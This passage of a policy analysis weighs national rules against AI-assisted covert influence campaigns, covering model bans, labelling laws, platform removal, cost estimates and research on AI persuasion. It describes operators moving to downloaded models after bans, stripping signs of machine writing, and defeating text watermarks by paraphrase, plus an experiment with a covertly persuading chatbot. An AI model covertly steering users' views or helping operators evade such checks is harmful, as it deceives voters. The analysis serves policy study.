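| The same analysis, eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, long-run range | 6 to 18 months |

Epoch AI's four months correspond to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not.

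For propaganda, it makes little difference which estimate of the lag is right. None of the nine operations in Anthropic's report used the company's most capable class of models, and a model a year behind the frontier can easily write short comments, translate and rewrite news. The lag probably matters more for building software such as the Istanbul platform, because a weaker model makes more mistakes over a long job. Even so, an operator who waits some months can get a model roughly as capable as the one a ban took away.

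Operators already use downloaded models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes status reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, though OpenAI could not confirm this. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says some banned users moved to open-source models. After Anthropic's ban, Mali's government ran its surveillance system locally with other models. That system was for spying on citizens, but a propagandist could make the same switch.

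This also biases the public record, because developers can report only on people who use their services. A campaign that ran entirely on downloaded models would not appear in any developer's report. OpenAI learned of the locally run models because someone pasted a status report into ChatGPT.

Still, the two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used an American model, through VPNs, to attack American technology policy while capable Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI doesn't know why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better English, or perhaps it was easier than setting up a model. Either reason suggests that losing access would hinder such operators, at least until the alternatives are equally convenient. The gap between closed models and those alternatives may also depend partly on the closed developers' own defences. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its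 Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and copy Claude's abilities. A rule that slowed such copying would, for a time, keep more capability with companies that a government can regulate.

### Software that survives a ban

When a developer closes an account, the software written with that account still exists. The Istanbul firm used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for managing its fake accounts. Unless somebody seizes those programs, the firm can connect them to a different model. NetzDG and similar laws avoided this problem because the company that deleted a post controlled the only copy that readers saw.

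A government could ban the sale of fake engagement. Since October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission has banned the sale of fake followers and views that come from bots or hijacked accounts when the buyer uses them to misrepresent influence for a commercial purpose. That wording probably doesn't cover election campaigning, but a legislature could write a law that does.

A ban on selling influence operations would bind sellers that have an address and a bank account. Anthropic found two operations run by advertising or marketing firms that also did ordinary commercial work. One of the firms was LKM Company, a French advertising agency, which Anthropic connects to about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. French authorities can visit LKM's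 offices more easily than Congolese or Brazilian authorities, whose countries the campaign targeted. So a seller ban works best when the seller's own country adopts it, even if the voters it protects live elsewhere.

### Labels on AI-made content

Several jurisdictions now require labels on AI-made material. These rules apply all year and cover much more than the deepfakes of candidates that election deepfake bans target.

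| Jurisdiction | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata, which platforms must look for |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Companies offering generative AI must disclose it and label realistic output |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Prominent labels, and large platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is AI-made |
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks on output, and disclosure of deepfakes and some text |

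Lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act shortly before its transparency duties took effect. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but kept the transparency duties, with one exception for older generators. That exception ended on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The duty to mark output has covered both older and newer generators only since then, so nobody can yet measure its full effect.

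Earlier audits found that platforms and image generators often failed to mark AI-made content properly. In 2025 the newsletter Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30 percent correctly. The same year The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video containing hidden data about its origin to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, in a description they had to open. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found that only a minority of 50 widely used image generators marked their output adequately.

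Labelling 30 percent of AI-made posts leaves readers little better off. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, 200 of them AI-made, and the platform labels 60 of those. Of the 940 posts without a label, 140 are still AI-made, or about 15 percent, compared with 20 percent of the whole feed. A reader who takes a missing label as a guarantee that a post isn't AI-made is worse informed than before.

Those figures come from testers who made no special effort to hide anything, but influence operators do make that effort. Anthropic found that operators asked the model to remove signs of automated writing, and that most of what they produced was text, which is harder to mark than an image. A program can mark text by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words, but a second model can destroy the pattern by paraphrasing the passage.

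The AI Act also exempts much of what these campaigns publish. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no disclosure if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Anthropic describes Russian state media staff who used Claude as a sub-editor in a newsroom with human editors, so such an outlet could argue that it owed readers no label. The rules cover politicians' and influencers' professional posts but largely exempt private individuals, according to Demokraatti's *EU sääntelee jatkossa myös poliitikkojen tuottamaa tekoälysisältöä* (2026). A hired operator posing as a private citizen would not qualify for the exemption, but a regulator would first have to discover the deception. Jenni Koskinen, a director at Finland's regulator, Traficom, told the news agency STT that Traficom mainly aimed to advise those bound by the rules and let them correct their mistakes.

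Some campaigns make little use of AI for their most important material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that people in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Labeling all AI-generated content would have flagged the promotional posts but not the copied articles that made the institute look authoritative.

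Like Maryland's ad law, the visible label depends on disclosure that a covert sponsor won't volunteer. Hidden marks are a little more promising because the developer inserts them, so they don't depend on the user's honesty. But they fail when the operator uses an open-weight model with the marking switched off, or when a platform strips the data on upload. China's rules also address services offered to the public in China, so they probably don't cover a police unit that runs a downloaded model to write posts for foreigners.

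Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, accepts that the rules can improve accountability but argues that they cannot address the wider threats to European democracies on their own. That seems right for covert campaigns. The labels are more likely to help when ordinary users carelessly share fakes, because those users have no reason to remove the labels.

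### Charges and registers against operators

South Korea's police mostly found domestic suspects, and US prosecutors have had no more success against foreign ones. In February 2018 they charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign. None of the 13 has stood trial. One company contested the case in court, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the charges against it, partly to avoid revealing sensitive methods.

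In April 2023 the United States charged 34 Chinese police officers with harassing dissidents through fake accounts. The user OpenAI banned was still polishing reports on very similar work in autumn 2025, and claimed that one province alone had 300 operators. Charges can keep suspects from travelling and make an operation public, but they evidently did not end this programme.

Commercial operators should be easier to regulate because they need clients, contracts and ordinary bank transfers, but it is difficult to prove who paid them. Anthropic saw signs that LKM's output served customers with an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. In the Malaysian case, it observed a request for a million artificial views in support of the sitting prime minister, which doesn't establish that he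 or his staff knew about it. The firm in that case also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A regulator that hired such a firm would have little interest in exposing it. Regulation depends heavily on a willing enforcer. In Hungary, the justice minister benefited from undeclared ads and no authority enforced the rules.

Registers of foreign influence are meant to expose the sponsor. Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme began in December 2018 and requires people to register if they lobby or campaign politically for a foreign government or related body. A parliamentary committee found significant flaws in its design and operation in 2024. Britain opened a similar register in July 2025. Australia passed its scheme together with criminal offences for covert foreign interference, but the first conviction came only in December 2023.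 The defendant, Di Sanh Duong, lived in Australia, and his case concerned a hospital donation meant to win influence over a minister, not online activity.

A register has the same weakness as ad disclosure, but worse, since registering would defeat the purpose of a covert campaign. Against such a campaign, it is mainly useful because it gives prosecutors a simpler offence to prove. They must show that a foreign sponsor was undeclared, but not that any post was false. That helps when a local agent is within reach, but not against an office in St Petersburg. AI may also reduce the need for local agents by writing fluent posts in any language.

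### Accounts and platforms

AI makes text cheap to replace, while fake accounts still cost money and take time to set up. This difference affects which platform duties are worth copying. In a hypothetical campaign, an operator wants to publish 1,000 posts from 50 fake accounts, which cost €4 each. A post costs €0.40 if a person writes it and €0.01 if a model does.

| Cost of the campaign | Human writers | AI model |
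|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | €600 | €210 |
| Platform deletes half of all posts, so the operator needs 2,000 | €1,000 | €220 |
| Platform bans every account once before it posts, so the operator needs 100 | €800 | €410 |

Deleting posts raises the human campaign's cost by two thirds and the AI campaign's by 5 percent. Banning accounts nearly doubles the AI campaign's cost. On these assumptions, a NetzDG-style duty to delete single posts would be much less effective against AI campaigns than against human ones, while a duty to remove networks would remain effective. The prices are invented, though, and AI is also making accounts cheaper to run. The Istanbul software prepared its accounts automatically before using them. But an operator still needs phone numbers, internet addresses and followers, which a language model can't supply.

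An account's follower count seems to matter most for a post's reach. A user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most-viewed post received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed received 57 on an account with 827. Follower counts can explain a gap that wide, but the quality of the writing can't, since the posts came from the same batch. The Hungarian campaigns bought their reach with ads instead.

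Platforms do catch such networks. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Takaichi. The surviving YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each. In another status report, operators claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Operators normally exaggerate their success to their superiors, so the low figure is believable, although nobody outside the operation has checked it.

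The European Commission's draft election guidelines of November 2026 move in this direction. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* describes what it would expect of the largest platforms:

- detect coordinated fake behaviour early and dismantle the network behind it
- assess suspicious trends before they go viral, and test recommendation systems for manipulation before every national election
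- label deepfakes clearly, keep the label when users share them, and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates
- report within 30 days of a vote on how they reduced the risks, and publish a version of the report

The second item responds to what happened on TikTok in Romania, and the label that survives sharing addresses the failure in The Washington Post's test. The report after each election would give monitors something they lacked in Hungary. But the guidelines would still not be binding, and the platforms would be reporting on themselves. The guidelines also leave out smaller services. The Chinese operators claimed to be active on more than 300 foreign platforms, and OpenAI found some of the Takaichi material on Pixiv, a Japanese art site.

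Political parties face a softer approach. *Digital platforms called to chip in on EU pledges on AI usage* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing separate guidance on AI in elections, which should lead to voluntary commitments by political actors. Only parties willing to appear under their own names will sign these commitments.

### Reaching the audience

Both developers rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community, to six. OpenAI put the posts about data centres and tariffs in category one, and Anthropic put the Malaysian and French operations in category two. These ratings describe where content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone. Several bans also came before the operators had time to build an audience.

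The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached category four because its radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, broadcast its material daily on 98.9 FM. Local news outlets also carried the material. According to All Eyes on Wagner, Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Across Anthropic's nine cases, the widest genuine reach came through state media, on radio, satellite and television.

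The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik is the closest precedent here, and AI makes little difference to it, because a government can take a station off the air without finding out who wrote the scripts or with which model. But this works only if the government wants to close the station. Much of Radio Lengo Songo's programming praised the Central African government, which had the power to close it.

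## Estimating what a unilateral AI rule would prevent and cost

Closing a radio station cuts off all its listeners at once. Online, a rule usually catches only part of an operation, often after much of the audience has seen it. A simple way to estimate what a rule achieves is to multiply four shares:

*share of exposure prevented = share of the operation within the rule's reach × share detected × share of views still to come at removal × share that does not reappear*

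A rule that is 50 percent effective at each of the four steps prevents 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the exposure, or about 6 percent. A rule that is fully effective at three steps but only 5 percent effective at the fourth prevents 5 percent.

Each share should be a proportion of views, not posts. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues tracked Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (2025). Among the posts in American English, the most popular 1 percent drew 58 percent of all likes, shares and comments, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025).

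### How many views are left

Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's domestic platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete illegal election posts, while foreign platforms took 13.6. If a post's daily views halve every three days, the share of views still to come after *t* days is 2^(−t/3), or 45 percent after 3.5 days and 4 percent after 13.6.

Three days is a generous assumption for most services. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) estimates that a post gets half its engagement within 52 minutes on X, 86 minutes on Facebook, 18 hours on Instagram and 10.6 days on YouTube.

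Steady halving also fits Facebook badly. Edelson's team found that posts typically got half their engagement within three hours, but 16.5 percent of all engagement came after 48 hours. The last row below uses a curve that matches both figures, in which the share of engagement still to come after *t* hours is (1 + t/0.75)^(−0.43).

| Share of views still to come | After 1 day | After 3.5 days | After 13.6 days |
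|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every three days | 79% | 45% | 4% |
| YouTube, halving every 10.6 days | 94% | 80% | 41% |
| Instagram, halving every 18 hours | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Facebook news posts, long-tailed curve | 22% | 13% | 7% |

The Facebook figures beyond two days are extrapolated, and all the measurements count engagement, which only approximates views. But the curve implies that 23 percent of engagement is still to come at 21 hours, which is close to the result of a direct test. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found that removals after a median of 21 hours prevented 21 percent of the engagement they had predicted. In the newer data, Edelson and colleagues put the share prevented at 24 to 30 percent.

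Slow removal still prevents a good deal on YouTube, unless the vote comes first.

The Korean delays are probably counted from the commission's request, but people can view a post as soon as it goes up. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the platforms' own 2024 records to measure how long illegal posts stayed online from the time they were posted. For hate speech, the estimated average was 10 days on TikTok and 12 on YouTube. Platforms say they usually act within a day of a complaint, so most of the delay comes before anybody complains. A legal deadline that starts with the complaint can't shorten that earlier delay.

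Counting remaining views can also understate the benefit of removing a post, because posts prompt other posts. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) models these chains. If each post prompts an average of 0.8 others, a chain averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts, including the first. If moderators remove each post after it has prompted an average of 0.6 others, the chain shrinks to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 posts. Removal then prevents a quarter of each post's direct follow-ups but half of the chain. For two real Twitter topics, removal within 24 hours would have prevented an estimated 13 and 29 percent of the harm.

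### Three rules, each worked twice

The table applies the formula to a labelling duty, a duty on platforms to remove covert campaigns, and a duty on AI developers to detect and ban their operators. M marks a measured input and A an assumed one. The timing inputs for removal combine a measured delay with the assumed three-day halving.

| | Labels, favourable | Labels, unfavourable | Removal, favourable | Removal, unfavourable | Developers, favourable | Developers, unfavourable |
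|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 80% (A) | 20% (A) | 90% (A) | 50% (A) | 70% (A) | 10% (A) |
| Detected | 50% (M) | 33% (M) | 84% (M) | 10% (M) | 50% (A) | 30% (A) |
| Views still to come | 100% (A) | 100% (A) | 45% (M, A) | 4% (M, A) | 90% (A) | 50% (A) |
| Does not reappear | 90% (A) | 50% (A) | 80% (A) | 4% (M) | 50% (A) | 10% (A) |
| **Result** | **36%** | **3%** | **27%** | **0.008%** | **16%** | **0.15%** |

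Labels leave the post up, so their result is the share of exposure that carries a label. AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI-made material it examined on TikTok. The 33 percent figure is the exact rate in Indicator's 2025 test. Both rates are probably too high for covert campaigns, whose operators try to remove the marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a review of such audits, concludes that labels have reached around half of AI-made posts at best, mostly through disclosure by the people posting.

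A label prevents nothing if readers are just as persuaded with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this and found no significant difference, which would put both label columns at zero. The strongest contrary result is in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), where short warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48 percent. Applying that reduction to the favourable column gives 17 percent. But those warnings came before a conversation with a chatbot, and a small tag on a post in a busy feed is likely to do much less.

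The measured inputs for removal are the best and worst detection rates from Meta's ad ban in Hungary, and the 4 percent of cases in which the Kutyakalandok page did not relaunch its video within a day. The assumed reach of 50 percent allows for material in closed online spaces, which Korean officials told Korea JoongAng Daily they struggle to police. If Facebook's measured 24 to 30 percent replaces the assumed 45 percent in the favourable column, the result falls to 15 to 18 percent.

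All the inputs for developers are guesses, because developers report only on the operators they catch. The favourable column describes a country where the main developers are based and which faces operators who depend on their models. The unfavourable column describes a country without such developers, facing operators who mostly run downloaded models.

Averaging the two columns would be a mistake because operators who are hard to detect are usually also good at coming back, so the unfavourable inputs tend to occur together. Better detection alone wouldn't help much against these operators. Even if the platform in the unfavourable removal case found everything, it would prevent only 0.08 percent (0.5 × 1 × 0.04 × 0.04). To reach 18 percent, it would also have to act within 3.5 days and block copies as effectively as in the favourable case.

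### How far AI-written messages shift opinion

Preventing exposure to a message matters only if the message would have changed what people think or do. When researchers show people messages in experiments, the messages often do change what they think or do. In the labelling experiment, the AI-written messages moved readers' views on policy by an average of 9.74 points.

Conversations with AI persuade people more than static messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to GPT-4.5 moved opinions on British politics 3.6 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model. That was a 52 percent gain, which implies that the message alone moved opinions about 7 points. With GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later. AI also beats expert human persuaders in written dialogue, according to *AI out-persuades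 expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about a real petition. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, participants were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so an operator may find it easier to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. The researchers warn that such conversations may be hard to scale up outside a paid survey.

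The best evidence on ordinary use is a field experiment from November 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some users to a version that argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else kept the normal chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind on the same subject.

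| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point shift has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so it could be zero. The stealth chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it do so. Users who did see this shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far less than after one open argument. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the overt one. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

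The tenfold gap between the two partly reflects timing. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, while many stealth users had last seen an argument weeks earlier. If 40 percent of the overt effect remained after a month, as in the GPT-4o experiment, the effect would be about 0.14, still four times the stealth effect.

### Why real operations achieve less

The field experiment tested a company manipulating its own customers, not a foreign agency running fake accounts. But the evidence on actual operations is consistent with its result. Eady and colleagues found no clear effect of the Russian accounts in 2016, and most of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic described reached few people.

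A message has several advantages in a laboratory experiment that it lacks in a social media feed. Participants are paid to read it to the end, see no distractions or rival arguments, and answer questions a few minutes later. Researchers also recruit a broad sample, while a real campaign mostly reaches people who already agree with it. In 2016, the Russian posts competed with far more posts from news media and politicians.

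Online persuasion doesn't always have small effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 American election in which people watched roughly 60 videos from five progressive-minded creators over five months. Their party preferences shifted more than they do with most well-studied campaign methods, even though only 20 percent of the videos shown to one group were political. In another experiment, about 140 political ads on Facebook or Instagram produced negligible changes. People seem to respond more to someone they have come to know than to ads.

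A covert sponsor could exploit that trust by paying influencers, as happened in Romania. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) gives reasons to expect influencers to be more persuasive than traditional media, but notes that the effect of foreign operations is still disputed. None of the three rules in the estimate would cover a real person who is secretly paid to express an opinion.

The results can be combined with the removal estimate. Suppose an operation targets 1 million voters, and removal spares the calculated share of them completely:

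| Assumed effect of the operation | Opinions shifted without a rule | Prevented, favourable removal case | Prevented, unfavourable removal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as one overt conversation (21 points) | 210,000 | 57,000 | 17 |
| As strong as stealth persuasion (1 point) | 10,000 | 2,700 | 1 |
| None, as in the 2016 Twitter study | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is the most plausible for a reasonably successful campaign, though it probably overstates the effect of an operation made up of scattered posts. If removal instead leaves everyone seeing 27 percent fewer posts, it may prevent less. In the field experiment, users with the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did not change any more.

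### What the rules cost

Nobody has added up the full cost of any of these laws, and the figures below come from different countries and laws.

| Cost | Best available figure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Company compliance | $200,000 to adapt Meta's ad library for Washington State, by the state's estimate | Staff to review ads |
| Public enforcement staff | 440 election officials in South Korea, or $11 million for six months if each costs $50,000 a year | Police and prosecutors |
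| Lawful content removed | 87.5 to 99.7 percent of the comments that disappeared in Germany, France and Sweden | Who deleted them, and why |
| Services withdrawn | €14 million of political ads in the three months before Germany's 2025 election, a market that Google and Meta have since closed | The value of the ads to voters and small parties |
| Transparency lost | Google's archive of political ads in the EU | No money value |
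| Litigation | About $3.5 million for Washington State's case against Meta | Meta's own lawyers, and six years of uncertainty |

The litigation figure is about $3.5 million, a third of the roughly $10.5 million in tripled legal costs in the judgment. The state recovers this money if the judgment stands, but a government that loses has to pay its own legal costs.

South Korea's spending on staff went well beyond the 440 officials. A joint task force of police, prosecutors and the election commission had 596 people on standby for the 2026 local elections, according to 楊 (2026), in *涉Deepfake介選案 韓國警方突襲搜索慶尚南道廳*, although some of the 440 may be among them. If the $11 million bought the favourable result in the example above, each opinion protected would cost about $4,100 with the stealth effect and $190 with the overt one. The officials also handled other election offences, so only part of the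 $11 million was spent on deepfakes.

The lawful speech lost to a rule is harder to value in money. On French YouTube, seven lawful comments disappeared for every illegal one, and on German Facebook about 330 did. A rule can also reduce speech by the people it is meant to help. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found that when Facebook removed vaccine misinformation, posts fell by 51 percent on anti-vaccine pages but also by 26 percent on pro-vaccine pages. It found no lasting fall in engagement with anti-vaccine content.

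Labels have a similar drawback. Earlier experiments reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that readers trusted headlines less when they carried an AI label, even if the headlines were true. A local newspaper that labels an AI-assisted article might lose readers' trust, while a hidden operator who ignores the rule would not.

Foreign retaliation, such as an extra American tariff, could cost more than everything in the table. A government can't plan for it in the same way, because the cost depends on who is in power in Washington.

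### When acting alone pays

A country gains from acting alone if the harm it prevents at home is worth more than the cost, whether or not other countries follow. Leakage, meaning exposure that moves to a service or model outside the rule, reduces the gain. Leakage does not include material that reappears on the same service, which the estimate already accounts for.

Suppose an operation would do 100 units of harm and a rule costs the equivalent of 10. In the favourable case, a removal duty prevents 27 units before leakage, so its benefit exceeds its cost as long as leakage stays below 1 − 10/27, or 63 percent. A developer duty prevents 16 units before leakage and breaks even when leakage is just over a third. In the unfavourable cases, both duties cost more than the harm they prevent, even without leakage.

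The bans on whole services give a rough idea of how much leakage to expect. After YouTube blocked Russian state channels, comments on other pro-Kremlin channels rose by about a tenth of what the blocked ones had lost. After Ukraine blocked VKontakte, Facebook gained about 59 percent as many users as VKontakte lost. The removal duty would still be worthwhile at either rate, though only just at the Ukrainian one, while the developer duty would be worthwhile only at the lower rate. Leakage is probably higher for AI models than for social networks, because an operator who changes models keeps the same accounts and followers, while one who changes networks has to rebuild an audience.

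Other countries' behaviour therefore matters more for some rules than for others. If South Korea makes platforms remove Korean-language deepfakes faster, Korean voters benefit whatever Japan does. If one country makes its developers ban covert operators, much of the benefit goes to voters abroad, and the operators can move to a developer in another country. The country bears the full burden of the rule but receives only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to do too little. The rule would work better if more countries adopted it, but it would not stop operators from using models they have already downloaded.

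### Acting now or waiting

The best argument for acting alone is that elections are national. Language, candidates and dates differ between countries, so a country that protects its own voters gets most of the benefit. South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, called deepfakes a new threat to democracy, and his government enforced its ban without waiting for an international rule. Austria's government had reason to call EU legislation too slow, since more than six years passed between Germany's act and the full application of the DSA, but Austria's own law failed in court.

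Other countries can also learn from the result. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis argued that one state could serve as a laboratory and try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. From 1 March 2027, Japan will require people who post realistic AI-made election images or videos to label them, and will require large platforms to reduce harm to fair elections, according to its communications ministry. South Korea bans such material close to a vote, so researchers could compare the two approaches.

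A national law is a useful test only if someone measures conditions before it takes effect, which South Korea did not do. Researchers still have almost three months to sample political posts in Japan before its new duties begin. A national law can also create risks for other countries, as Turkey's use of the German example showed.

The argument for waiting, which Felix Simon made in *Transformer* in September 2026 ("AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet"), starts from the small effects. Velez and colleagues don't oppose regulation, and they warn that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But they argue that outsiders can detect a chatbot's covert persuasion by regularly auditing its answers, since any manipulation has to appear there. Audits cost far less than a ban and remove no lawful speech. Audits don't work for fake accounts, because the operators can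 use any model and show the public only the finished posts.

Waiting also has risks, which depend on the size of the next operation. If operations stay as weak as the ones researchers have measured, a country loses little by collecting data for one election before it legislates. If operators learn to hold millions of long conversations, or to hire enough trusted influencers, the laboratory results become a better guide to the effects of real operations. A country without detection staff or access to platform data can't acquire them during a campaign.
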